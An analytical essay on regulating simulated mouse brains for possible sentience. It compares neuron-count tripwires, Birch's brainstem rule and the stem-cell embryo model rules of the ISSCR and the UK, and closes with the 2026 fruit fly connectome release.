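The best-measured part of the mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain's volume. MICrONS, a research programme funded by the US government, recorded neurons in this block while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the resulting map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though software detected the synapses and people are still proofreading a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. That report's summary sheet gives $1 billion as the budget threshold for a connectome of the whole mouse brain, or about $14 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

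MICrONS also gave modellers recordings of activity from many of the mapped neurons, which a connectome doesn't include. In 2025 a team from Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford University trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice and applied it to the MICrONS mouse. The network predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of images absent from its training, such as moving dots. The values it learned for each neuron also helped predict that neuron's anatomical type, so it had probably captured real properties of the cells. But the team didn't build the network from the connectome, so it is a simulation of visual cortex, not an emulation.

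The Allen Institute has a more biological model of about 230,000 neurons in a column of visual cortex. Its modellers set the connections by statistical rules, such as how often two types of cell connect at a given distance. They tuned the connection strengths to get realistic firing rates, then showed the model drifting stripes and compared its responses with recordings from living mice.

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built larger circuits. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes one with 4.2 million detailed neurons, which the team tested by repeating laboratory experiments in simulation. A reviewer noted that the network tends towards highly synchronised activity and thought this could also be called epileptic. Only part of the model is public, so an outside board could not rerun all of it. The model is of a young rat. A laboratory assembling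 a mouse brain model might reasonably borrow from it, but the board would then have to record the borrowed parts as rat.

The largest part is a whole mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's November 2025 announcement, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, gives its size as almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. According to the website of Neulite, the program that simulated the neurons, each neuron follows the "perisomatic" model, in which the active membrane channels are at the cell body and the branches conduct signals passively.

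The wiring is less detailed than the neurons. The data came from a database of single cells and an atlas of how strongly each region projects to the others. Neither source records which cell connects to which, so the modellers had to generate the individual synapses.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity and neuromodulators and that its sensory input has little detail. He said that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it "complete or accurate". The announcement shows the cortex in a resting state but reports no comparison with recordings from living mice. A board would therefore have better evidence about the 230,000-neuron column than about the cortex model, which has 40 times as many neurons.

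### Human scale without a human connectome

Computing power is no longer a barrier to simulating as many neurons as a mouse has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

Like the Fudan model, the simulation has as many neurons as a human brain and takes its wiring from brain scans. Feng's group divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, supplied an estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks connects. The group turned the estimates into probabilities:

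p_ij = w_ij / Σ_k w_ik

Here w_ij is the estimated strength of the connection from block i to block j, and the sum runs over every block k that receives connections from i. There are roughly 400 million possible pairs of blocks, so each number in this table stands for about 250,000 synapses on average. The program draws the individual synapses at random, with strengths and delays that follow a bell curve.

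The program can save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses each time the neuron spikes, instead of storing them. It does this from a seed, a starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable. If a board asked for the connectome of such a model, the laboratory could hand over only the connection probabilities and the seed, and a different seed would give different synapses.

The method works only because the synapses never change, since a synapse altered by learning could not be regenerated from a seed. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

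To show the model's activity, they plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from four blocks of cortex in a normal version and an epileptic one. They compare the two versions with each other rather than with a recording. A model with about 25,000 times fewer neurons has better evidence behind it. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* compares a network of 3.5 million neurons with electrical recordings from human frontal cortex and with brain scans. The network reproduced some aspects of resting activity after the modellers strengthened the connections between areas.

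A mouse brain would be far easier to simulate in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one takes 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second, and the Shenzhen simulation sustained 24 quadrillion. A laboratory could already fill a model shaped like a mouse brain with 70 million randomly connected neurons, and a tripwire that counted only neurons would apply to it in full.

### The cerebellum and the 90% test

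Counting neurons can also fail in the other direction, because most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) broke down the brains of 19 young male mice into loose cell nuclei and counted them.

| Part of the brain | Average neurons | Range across mice | Share |
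|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 30.7 million | 16.2 to 47.0 million | 62% |
| Cortex, including the hippocampus | 9.9 million | 7.3 to 12.9 million | 20% |
| Brainstem, thalamus and other remaining areas | 8.8 million | 5.1 to 17.6 million | 18% |

The shares are fractions of 49.3 million, the sum of the three averages. The group's average for the whole brain is lower, at 47.5 million, probably because some animals lack a figure for some part. The cerebellum has 65% of that lower total. Both totals leave out the olfactory bulbs, which have another 2.8 million.

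A model of everything except the cerebellum would therefore have only about 38% of the neurons. However accurate it was, it would fall far short of the 90% that the 2025 survey requires of a "whole brain". But a laboratory could leave out 4.9 million neurons from the remaining areas and still meet that threshold. That is more than half of the neurons in those areas, and it might include the entire brainstem, which a mouse needs to stay awake.

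Neuron count is a poor basis for a rule about suffering. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, a paper about brain tissue grown from stem cells, Birch (2024) uses the cerebellum to warn against guessing from neuron counts. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cortex 16 billion, but there is strong evidence that the cerebellum does not generate conscious experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements, but their cognitive development can be otherwise normal. They have perhaps a fifth of the usual number of neurons, so even a perfect emulation of such a person's brain would fail a test that required 90% of the usual human count.

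The test also has no fixed total from which to calculate 90%. The 19 mice were all the same age and sex, but their whole-brain counts ranged from 38.9 million to 63.6 million. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* (Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues, 2018) reports 50.5 million neurons in another common laboratory strain, excluding a small piece of the cerebellum that often broke during dissection. The usual figure of 70 million comes from an earlier study. By that figure, a program that copied all 50.5 million neurons would cover 72% of a mouse brain and fail the test.

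A regulator could fix this second problem by calculating the percentage from the number of neurons in the animal that the laboratory scanned. Requiring 90% of the neurons in each region, instead of 90% overall, would stop a laboratory from passing with a model that has no brainstem. An accurate model that lacks only the cerebellum would still fail.

### Parts with different owners

Several institutions usually contribute to a large model. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), which announced the Fugaku cortex, lists five institutions in two countries. The Allen Institute provided the biological data and the model-building software, and the research institute RIKEN developed the computer with Fujitsu. If a rule required "the developer" of a mouse brain model to notify someone, each of the five could reasonably think the duty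 was another's.

The parts can also run in two separate programs that exchange signals during the simulation, which is called co-simulation. *Arbor-TVB* describes an example that starts from a coarse network of the whole mouse brain, in which each region is a single unit with an average level of activity. The modellers replaced one unit with a network of individual neurons in a second program, started seizure-like activity there, and followed its spread through the other regions. *Multiscale co-simulation design pattern for neuroscience applications* describes a similar setup with 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory model neurons from the hippocampus.

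Both are ordinary research tools, and neither is close to a model of a whole mouse brain. But the same technique could join much larger parts. Suppose three laboratories have accurate models, one of the cerebellum, one of the cortex, and one of the rest of the brain. By the shares in the table, any two of these models together contain less than 90% of the neurons. If the laboratories connected their programs for an afternoon, they could run a complete mouse brain. An inspector who visited them the next morning would find three partial models, each legal to build and run without telling anyone.

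The afternoon's run crosses the 90% line at an identifiable moment, but gradual assembly is harder to regulate when no single step seems to matter. Adding a thalamus to a simulated cortex does not make it a mouse, and it would be odd to say that then adding a brainstem does. At each step, the laboratory can truthfully say that it has added one part to a program that nobody considered a mouse. After enough steps, it will have something that most people would call a mouse, even though nobody would have stopped any of the individual steps.

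### Six stages of one mouse

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory assembles a simulated mouse in six stages, and every part is accurate. It starts with a column of visual cortex and extends this to the whole cortex. It adds the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, and then the brainstem. It then connects the model to a virtual body, and finally lets the connections between neurons change with experience.

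A board could apply four tests at each stage, including the 90% test. Another is the survey's standard for a minimal brain emulation, which requires nearly all the neurons and an accurate connectome. A third is whether the model's behaviour matches that of living mice, including the markers of sentience that Birch looks for in animals.

The remaining test is the brainstem rule, which Birch proposes for lab-grown brain tissue. Under this rule, tissue of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops or grows connections into a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent of a brainstem would also count.

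Birch chose the brainstem because theorists with very different views agree that a human without a working one cannot be sentient. On some theories, the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, is enough for sentience without a cortex. On others, the cortex produces experience and the brainstem only enables it to do so. Birch offers the rule as a sufficient condition, so it does not rule out sentience in tissue without a brainstem. He wrote it for living cells, so applying it to software also requires assuming that a program could feel something, which is incompatible with Seth's biological naturalism.

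| Stage | Share of neurons | 90% test | Minimal emulation | Brainstem rule | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Column of visual cortex | 0.5% | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Whole cortex | 20% | No | No | Only with an artificial arousal system | No |
| 3. Thalamus added | 20 to 38% | No | No | Only with an artificial arousal system | No |
| 4. Brainstem added | At most 38% | No | No | Yes, if it produces sleep and waking | No |
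| 5. Body added | At most 38% | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, for behaviour that needs no learning |
| 6. Plasticity added | At most 38% | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, including learned behaviour |

The model never triggers the 90% test, because the laboratory hasn't included the cerebellum. It doesn't trigger the minimal-emulation test either, even if the laboratory has measured every synapse in the parts it does include. Plasticity doesn't change this, because it isn't on the survey's list. At the end of stage 6, the laboratory would have a program that sleeps, wakes, moves and learns from experience, but it would still count as a partial model under both tests. Adding the cerebellum, the part that matters least for sentience, would then trigger the 90% test, and also the minimal-emulation test if the wiring came from an accurate connectome.

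The brainstem rule takes effect at stage 4, which is much more sensible. It depends on what the brainstem does, so having a module called "brainstem" isn't enough to meet it. For example, some blocks in the Shenzhen simulation represent the brainstem, but its makers describe no sleep or waking. Before accepting that a model met the condition, a board would want to see the cortex alternate between patterns typical of sleep and waking, then lose the waking pattern when someone silenced the brainstem's arousal neurons.

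This would take a lot of computing. The Fugaku cortex needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Mice sleep in many short bouts, so three simulated hours might be enough to see several cycles, but at that speed, simulating them would occupy the whole supercomputer for four days. A laboratory that ran its model for only a few simulated seconds at a time could truthfully report finding no cycles, because its runs would be too short to show one.

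Artificial equivalents of the brainstem make the earlier stages harder to judge. A modeller who has only a cortex might add a few lines of code that switch it between a sleep-like and a waking state every ten minutes. Whether this satisfies the rule depends on why one thinks the brainstem matters. If it matters only because it switches the cortex on, the timer is an adequate substitute, and the whole cortex at stage 2 deserves attention. If the midbrain itself produces feeling, the timer reproduces nothing important, and a laboratory that started with the brainstem would have had a sentience candidate before it added any cortex. The rule mentions the midbrain but allows a functional equivalent, and it does not specify which functions the equivalent must have beyond arousal and sleep.

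The model cannot match a mouse's behaviour before stage 5 because it has nothing to move. None of the six stages includes the spinal cord, which had about 650,000 neurons in the mice Herculano-Houzel and colleagues studied. Most likely, a trained controller would have to turn the brain's signals into muscle movements instead. The digital sphinx showed how much of an animal's behaviour such a controller can produce by itself.

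Because the model has no cerebellum, an accurate version should be clumsy, as an animal without one is. If the virtual mouse ran as smoothly as a healthy mouse, the board should suspect that the controller was responsible. Mice with a damaged cerebellum would be a better comparison than healthy mice, because scoring the model against healthy mice would penalise it for clumsiness it should have.

Any of Birch's markers that depend on lasting memories would have to wait until stage 6. Even a simulated mouse with all the markers would not be covered by Birch's proposal for emulated animals, which is worded to include only complete emulations. A board could still count the program as a candidate, but it would have to argue for this with little support from the proposal's text.

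### Judging the combined system

One remedy is to apply the tests to everything that exchanges signals during a run, regardless of who owns the parts or where they are. The three laboratories in the earlier example would then count as having run a whole mouse brain, and whoever started the joint run could be required to give notice beforehand. This approach covers models with divided ownership or temporary connections, and it applies the tests to the combined system, which is what might suffer.

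The boundary of a combined system is hard to define, though. The coarse network in the seizure study covers the entire mouse brain and one of its regions contains individual neurons, so a carelessly written rule would treat it as a whole-brain model. A rule that counted only the detailed parts would let a laboratory stay below the threshold by keeping one region coarse.

Laboratories could also run the parts separately. One could record the output of its simulated thalamus and send the file to another, which would play it into a simulated cortex a week later. The cortex would receive exactly the signals it would have received in a joint run, but it couldn't affect the thalamus. Someone would have to decide whether this one-way link joins the two systems, and neuroscience doesn't currently provide an answer.

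### Judging the planned end point

A regulator could instead judge a project by what it is meant to become. Embryo research faces a similar question about models that researchers build from stem cells. In brain simulation the target is obvious, since Arkhipov said in the Fugaku announcement that the long-term goal is to build "whole-brain models, eventually even human models". Under this approach, the project would come under the rules for a whole mouse at stage 1, when changing the plan is still easy. Birch's licence is similar, because an attempt is enough to require one.

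Plans are poor evidence of results. The Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a mouse brain and ended in 2024 without having done so. Under an end-point rule, it would have spent almost two decades under restrictions meant for a simulation it never produced. The rule would also penalise laboratories for being open about their goals. Two laboratories with identical models of visual cortex would have different duties because one had mentioned a whole mouse in a press release, and both would soon describe their goals more modestly. The three laboratories that joined their programs for an afternoon might never have had a common plan to judge.

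### Listing key components

A regulator could also list the components that matter and require a review when a laboratory adds one of them to a model. The brainstem rule is a list with one entry, and a longer list might add the pathways that carry pain signals, a body that can be damaged, and the ability to learn from punishment. Laboratories would know in advance which additions required a review, and including a cerebellum would no longer affect whether a model was reviewed.

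Every entry on the list relies on a theory of sentience, and Birch describes five broad positions that he thinks reasonable people can hold. They range from the view that sentience needs brain mechanisms found only in primates to the view that insects can have it with quite different structures. On the most restrictive view, no emulated mouse would be sentient and the list would be pointless. On theories that place experience in the cortex, a list that began with the brainstem might miss a cortex that modellers kept active in another way. Birch answers that a precaution needs the support of only one reasonable theory. That is a good reason to include the brainstem, but it also means the list will grow as people defend new theories.

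A list can also cover trivial programs. Sleep researchers model the switch between sleep and waking with a handful of equations. Such a switch arguably counts as an artificial brainstem when attached to a small cortical model, and the rule as written makes no exception for size. Birch rejects small size as a reason for confidence that a system is not sentient, since bees have only about a million neurons and are sentience candidates. A board would therefore need another reason to allow these models, such as that they contain nothing resembling a midbrain.

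### Reviewing each merge

The most direct response to gradual assembly is to have a board review the result of every merge. The thalamus, the brainstem and the body would be added in turn, and the board could stop the project at any of these steps.

It would also cover many other combinations, nearly all of them harmless. Eight modules can form 247 combinations of two or more, and in co-simulation a new one may take only an afternoon to set up. A group studying epilepsy might swap one region after another into a coarse network to find where seizures spread fastest, and under this remedy it would need approval for each swap. Small laboratories would suffer most, because they have no staff to write the applications.

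Reviewing each merge might not solve the problem. Reviewers tend to ask what has changed since the last approval, and each step in gradual assembly changes little. A board that compared stage 4 with stage 3, then stage 5 with stage 4, could reasonably approve all six stages without ever assessing the total change. To avoid this, it would have to compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the living mouse, which would amount to the combined-system remedy with more administrative work.

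### A workable combination

If approval for a harmless model, such as a simulated visual cortex, took longer than approval for an experiment on mice, some laboratories would use the mice. Birch argues that any ban should be targeted so that lower-risk work can continue, and that boards should not automatically prefer experiments on clearly sentient animals to experiments on systems that might be sentient. Birch also notes that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of living cortex for many years without anyone suggesting a risk of sentience, so there is a reasonable case for not restricting work on isolated pieces of simulated cortex.

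The remedies work better together, each in a limited role. A short list of components could determine which models need review. For those models, the board would judge the combined system, including any part that another laboratory supplied for a single run, and compare it with a living mouse instead of last year's version. Stated plans would lead only to a brief notice, which would burden an honest laboratory very little and give it less reason to hide its ambitions.

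Under this arrangement, the Allen Institute's visual column, the Blue Brain circuits, the hippocampus model and the seizure study would need no review, because none of them has a working arousal system. The Fugaku cortex would not need review yet, but its makers would send a notice because they intend to build the rest of the brain. The Shenzhen model's makers would have to answer a question about its brainstem, and on the published evidence they could do so in a paragraph. The imaginary mouse would need review at stage 4, before it had a body or could learn anything, and whoever connected the brainstem would have to report it.

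## Stem-cell embryo models and the test of equivalence

Biologists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early human embryos, without an egg or sperm. Regulators have therefore had to decide when such a model counts as an embryo, and one set of rules has already needed rewriting. This is probably the closest precedent for a board deciding whether a simulated brain counts as a mouse brain.

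### Models that embryo law did not foresee

A stem-cell-based embryo model starts from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body. Researchers take these cells from existing embryonic cell lines or make them by reprogramming adult cells. Under the right conditions, the cells organise themselves into three-dimensional structures. A blastoid resembles the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms about five days after fertilisation, and a gastruloid resembles a stage about two weeks after fertilisation, when the embryo changes from a single layer into multiple layers. Some models also contain extraembryonic tissues, which normally form the placenta and yolk sac.

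The models help biologists study why some pregnancies fail in the weeks after an embryo implants in the womb, a period that is very hard to observe. Laboratories can also produce the models in large numbers and alter their genes.

Many countries restrict research on embryos. In the UK, researchers may keep a human embryo in the laboratory until the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. The streak marks where the rear of the body will form, and an embryo can no longer split into twins after it appears. The rule is easy to enforce because the experiment must end by day 14 even if nobody checks for the streak.

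It applies only to embryos, however, and legal definitions of an embryo differ. Holm (2025) points out in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* that UK law defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular and doesn't settle whether any model is included. The Dutch definition covers cells with the capacity to develop into a human being. The Australian definition includes entities with a human genome that could develop as far as the primitive streak, whatever process started them. In the US, a 1996 restriction on federal funding lists the ways an embryo can originate, and Live Science's *Should we rethink our legal definition of a human embryo?* reports that current models aren't covered.

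The same blastoid can count as an embryo in one country and a model in another. Australia treats blastoids as equivalent to embryos, according to *Regulating stem cell–based embryo model research in Japan*, while Japan's 2026 guidelines treat models as distinct from embryos (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026, *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*).

A regulator can apply a definition based on origin by reading a laboratory's records, but that definition will miss anything made in a new way. A definition based on potential covers new methods, but someone has to determine that potential. A board assessing a brain simulation has much the same choice between asking where the wiring came from and asking what the program can do.

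### The 2021 split between integrated and non-integrated models

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which has nearly 5,000 members, publishes guidelines that many laboratories, funders and journals use. The guidelines are not law, and local law takes precedence. In 2021 the society divided embryo models into two classes. Integrated models contained the relevant embryonic and extraembryonic tissues and might realistically have developed further as a whole. Research on them needed approval from a specialist committee. Non-integrated models reproduced only some aspects of the embryo, and researchers normally just had to report them.

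The split between integrated and non-integrated models lasted four years. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stem cell-based embryo models* that it gave special weight to the trophoblast, the tissue that helps form the placenta, because a model with a trophoblast might one day be able to implant. But in newer models, organised development doesn't seem to require a trophoblast. Even gastruloids, which counted as non-integrated, can form complex embryonic structures if researchers add the chemical signals that the missing tissues would normally send.

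A laboratory could therefore leave out a tissue, supply its signals in the dish, and stay in the category with lighter review even if its model is quite advanced. A rule that counts neurons has a similar weakness, because a laboratory could avoid review by leaving out the cerebellum.

The table shows how the working group led by Clark and Janet Rossant proposed to reclassify some human models. The hypoblast is a tissue that contributes to the yolk sac.

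| Model | What it contains | 2021 rules | Proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophoblast organoid | Supporting tissue only | Exempt | Exempt |
| Flat patterned colony | Body-forming cells in two dimensions | Report | Exempt |
| Gastruloid | Body-forming cells in three dimensions | Report | Full review |
| Peri-gastruloid | The same, with either trophoblast or hypoblast | Report | Full review |
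| Blastoid | Body-forming cells, trophoblast and hypoblast | Full review | Full review |

### What the society's rules now require

The society adopted these proposals in August 2025. The current text, ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), requires specialist review of "all approaches that lead to spatially organized 3D" embryo models. Models that lack a trophoblast or other extraembryonic tissue are not exempt.

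The depth of the review depends on how complex the model is. Researchers must justify the model scientifically, explain why a simpler one would not do, and propose a time limit tied to the stage of development they want to study. The limit cannot be open-ended, and researchers need the committee's agreement to extend it. They also report to the committee as the work proceeds.

The guidelines also prohibit transferring a human embryo model into the womb of a person or an animal, or growing one in an artificial system designed to bring it to viability (ectogenesis), whatever the purpose. A committee can enforce the ban on transfer without measuring how closely a model resembles an embryo, because the ban covers all models, however simple or complete.

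Organoids, which model single organs or tissues, remain exempt from specialist review, even if they model brain tissue. The ISSCR finds no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in them that would justify it, but warns that issues could arise as researchers grow them for longer or join several together.

Review depends on what kind of model the laboratory is making, and it becomes stricter as the models improve. It does not require a committee to find that a model is equivalent to an embryo, and Clark and colleagues state that existing models are not.

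The new rules still leave some gaps. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, note that committees usually review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop a trophoblast under one exempt protocol and a womb lining under another, then later combine them with an embryo model. This is the gradual-assembly problem in living cells. Lewis and Holm propose that researchers consult the committee, or send it a brief notice, once they plan a step that is "intended, or reasonably expected" to make a later model more like a whole embryo.

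The second half of that phrase would also help with brain simulation, because a board could ask what a competent modeller would expect the combined program to do, regardless of the laboratory's stated goals.

### The tests that Rivron and colleagues proposed

In August 2023, the developmental biologist Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed in *Cell* that the law define an embryo by what it can become. Scimex's *Is it time to rethink how we define a human embryo?* quotes their definition of an embryo as a group of human cells that, together with whatever performs the functions of the extraembryonic tissues and the womb, "have the potential to form a fetus".

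This definition treats the cells and their life support as one system. Cells that could never become a fetus in an ordinary dish might count as an embryo once connected to a good enough artificial womb. This is like judging a brain model together with every program it exchanges signals with.

The guidelines prohibit putting a human embryo model in a womb, which would be the obvious way to measure its potential. Rivron's group therefore proposed two indirect tests to identify the "tipping points" at which a model would legally become an embryo.

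One test involves examining the human model in the laboratory. Holm describes the evidence as morphological, meaning it concerns the model's form as it develops. Live Science describes the test as a way to determine whether someone could feasibly grow a fetus from the model.

In the other test, researchers would make a similar model from the cells of another species, such as a pig or monkey, and transfer it into a host. If it grew into a live, fertile animal, that would be evidence that the human version has similar potential. Neither test would prove what the human model could become, but the group thinks that together they would make people more certain.

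A model that passed would receive protection similar to an embryo's. In the UK, that would presumably mean a licence and the 14-day limit. The group wanted to agree on the tests while models were still far from passing. Rivron told GEN in 2023 that no animal embryo model had ever formed a newborn (*New definition of embryo, embryo models proposed*). In 2025 Clark and colleagues wrote that blastoids from mice, cows, pigs and monkeys had shown only limited development after transfer.

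### Objections to the tests

Holm has three main objections. The first is that the laboratory test comes too late. By the time researchers see that a human model develops exactly as an embryo does, they have already made something with an embryo's potential. To stop before that point, they have to stop at a model that would fail the test, and they can't use the test to work out which one.

Second, the animal test works as a warning only if the animal model reaches the tipping point before the human model, and there is no obvious reason why it always should. If pig models were harder to make than human ones, the human model could reach the tipping point while the pig evidence still looked reassuring.

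His remaining objection is about what counts as the same model. Suppose a model fails both tests, and a laboratory then replaces its trophoblast with one from a real embryo. The model's potential may change a great deal, so the earlier result no longer applies. A rule could require new tests after any change that affects the model's potential, but researchers would need to know before testing which changes affect it. A board assessing brain simulations would face the same problem with every software update.

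Lewis and Holm add that species differ in how embryos implant and form a placenta. They accept animal results as useful background but don't think such results should be decisive when a committee considers longer time limits or more complex human models.

Even a perfect test of equivalence would not settle whether the law should regulate a model as an embryo. Holm reports that Emma Cave, who writes on healthcare law, argues against regulating models as embryos even if they are identical in form and function. Holm thinks this is clearly incompatible with consistent regulation, but Cave's argument shows that equivalence leads to a legal duty only if a legislature has said that it does.

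### Who sets the limits in the UK

UK law does not directly address embryo models, so a working group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists wrote Cambridge Reproduction's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Generation and Use of Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models* (2024). Under the code, a national oversight committee reviews every project involving a human embryo model, and a register records each application and its outcome.

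The group decided against a single time limit for all models. Models are not created by fertilisation, so they have no obvious day 0. Different models also start at different stages, develop at different speeds, and may skip stages or go through them in another order. The committee instead approves a limit for each project, which must be the shortest time that achieves the scientific goal. Researchers must also specify in advance how they will end the experiment.

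The code relies on judgement rather than a measured threshold to decide equivalence. Under the code, if the best scientific opinion were that a model could very likely develop fully in a human womb, people should no longer call it a model and should govern it as an embryo. It does not propose a specific experiment for deciding this, such as Rivron's animal test.

In 2025 the committee was still mostly a plan. BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended* reported that members of the team were seeking funding to put the code into practice.

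The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reviewed the subject in November 2024. Its *Human stem cell-based embryo models* recommends first establishing the voluntary code, then strengthening regulatory control, and finally settling on a permanent scheme. The council wants legislation to distinguish models from embryos and to set red lines, so Parliament would set the most important limits rather than a committee of experts. One red line is transferring a model into a person or animal. Another, described in BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, is developing a model that can feel pain or has awareness, if that ever becomes possible.

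Opinion on fixed limits remains divided. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) proposes two levels of oversight based on a single fixed limit, an approach close to the one the UK group rejected.

The red line on pain is easier to respect with embryo models than it would be with simulated brains. The UK code cites a medical review which concluded that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks, and no current model is close to that stage. Embryo researchers therefore have a wide safety margin that doesn't depend on measuring pain. Someone who simulates an adult mouse brain has no such margin, because they start with the organ that produces pain in the living animal.

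### What a board could borrow

The most useful idea is to review a whole class of models without first deciding whether any of them is equivalent to the original. For brains, the class might consist of all programs that join several regions to reproduce the organisation of an animal's whole brain. Models of a single region would stay exempt from review, as organoids are. Simple programs in the class would get only a short review.

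Embryo models also show that a list of components should refer to functions. The 2021 rules depended on whether particular tissues were present, but researchers could supply a missing tissue's signals by other means. A list for brain models that named the brainstem only as a structure would likewise miss an artificial equivalent, which Birch's wording covers.

Journals could help with enforcement. The 2025 guidelines recommend that papers on embryo models state which category of review applies. A paper on a brain simulation could similarly state, in a few sentences, the species, the regions included, the level of biological detail and who reviewed the work.

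A board can also agree on its tests before any program is likely to pass them. Agreeing early is politically easier, because no laboratory yet has a finished simulation to defend, and it prevents anyone from choosing a pass mark to suit a particular result.

Researchers can't legally test whether a human embryo model would survive in a womb. They could test how a simulated mouse reacts to an injury, but if it can suffer, the test would cause suffering. A board could instead ask whether the laboratory's method had already worked on a lower species, such as a fly or a zebrafish. If the same way of scanning, choosing neuron models and filling in missing values had produced a simulated fish that behaved correctly on held-out tests, the board would have good reason to take the mouse version seriously before anyone tested it for pain.

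Failure in the lower species would be much less informative. A method that leaves out signalling by drifting chemicals, for example, might fail on a worm and still work on a mouse.

Holm's worry about the order of events also applies to brain simulations, at least for size. Laboratories have already run a model of the whole mouse cortex, although nobody has a validated simulation of a worm. A board that waited for successful simulations of worms, flies and fish before it considered simulations of mice could easily be too late.

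### Where the comparison fails

An embryo receives protection largely because of what it may become. On the view Holm examines, this potential has to be active and come from within. A healthy embryo in a womb grows its own organs, whereas a simulated cortex gains a brainstem only if a programmer adds one. Rivron's question about what the cells could become therefore has no close counterpart for most brain simulations. A board has to ask what the program does now, or what people plan to add to it.

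The ISSCR's categories also apply only to human embryo models, so a mouse embryo model needs no review under them. The rules therefore offer no precedent for how much protection an artificial mouse should get, which a board would need to know.

Embryos have a clearer timetable than brain simulations do. Biologists know roughly when a human embryo forms a hollow ball, implants and develops a primitive streak, so they can match a model to the stage it resembles. But embryo models can skip stages, which makes the timetable less useful. Beyond 14 days, human data come mostly from rare tissue after terminated pregnancies, so the most advanced models have the least to be compared with. Modellers of the mouse brain have a similar problem because recordings cover so few of its neurons.

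A simulation of an adult brain has no early stages. It may produce only noise until someone corrects an error in the code, then show a normal cycle of sleep and waking the next day, so a committee that expected gradual development would get no warning.

Time limits need the most adjustment. Suppose a board allowed a simulated mouse to run for 24 hours. At the slowest speed reported for the Fugaku cortex, 24 simulated hours would take 32 days. A simulation running ten times faster than real time would finish in 2.4 hours. The limit should refer to simulated time, because that is how long any experience would last for the mouse.

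Pausing is easy to deal with, and embryo law already has a rule for it. The UK's 14-day limit excludes time the embryo spends in storage. A board could likewise stop counting whenever the program stops.

The 24-hour limit is harder to enforce when the program can be copied. A laboratory could run 1,000 copies for one hour each, producing 1,000 hours of simulated life without any copy reaching the limit. It could also save the program after 23 hours and send the file to a colleague, who would start a new clock. Or it could return the program to an earlier state and run the same painful hour repeatedly. To prevent this, the board would have to limit the total time across all copies and reruns, and require every saved file to include a record of the time used.

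Ending an experiment is also less final with a brain simulation than with an embryo model. The UK code lists ways to terminate an embryo model irreversibly, such as heating it to 56°C or fixing it with chemicals. Deleting a simulated mouse removes only one copy, and the laboratory can restart the simulation from any backup. A board that orders a halt would need to know where the other copies are, which is hardly possible once someone has put the file on a public website.

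## The 2026 fly connectome release and duties to notify

On 3 September 2026, researchers announced that anyone could download the wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire nervous system. Two days later, a student showed a simulation, based on the map, that controlled a fly in a video game. By the end of the month there were hundreds of such programs, some of them running on home computers. No existing notification law seems to have required their makers to report them, so a board checking whether any had crossed a tripwire would first have had to find them.

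### The map and the programs built on it

HHMI Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, led the work on the map, known as MaleCNS, with Google and other partners over about a decade. Like the map that the Santa Cruz group used, MaleCNS includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. Google's announcement, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), gives its size as over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the full description the same day in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*.

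Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), a Chinese article on the craze that followed, credits Evan Sinclair Smith with starting it. Smith, a computer science graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected the map to the game Minecraft. Events in the game act as inputs to the simulated neurons, whose activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. Other people soon had simulated flies parking cars, slicing kebabs and writing LinkedIn posts.

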